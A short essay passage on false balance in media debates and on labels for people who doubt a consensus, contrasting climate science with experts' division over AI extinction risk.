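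The evidence on false balance is a good reason to answer false claims and to say how many experts reject them. Speakers can do both without explaining why anyone believes the claims. For example, a presenter can say that almost all climate scientists disagree with a guest without bringing up the guest's fears or salary. Researchers have also used neutral terms. Anderegg and colleagues sorted scientists into "convinced" and "unconvinced", and the Breakthrough Institute's article describes a survey project that calls members of the public "doubtful" or "dismissive" to avoid alienating them.

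The argument from false balance also depends on how far experts agree. A debate with one speaker on each side misrepresents climate science, but it does not misrepresent expert opinion on AI in the same way, because researchers are deeply divided over whether AI could cause human extinction. A presenter who called a researcher a denier for doubting that risk would mislead the audience about the field.
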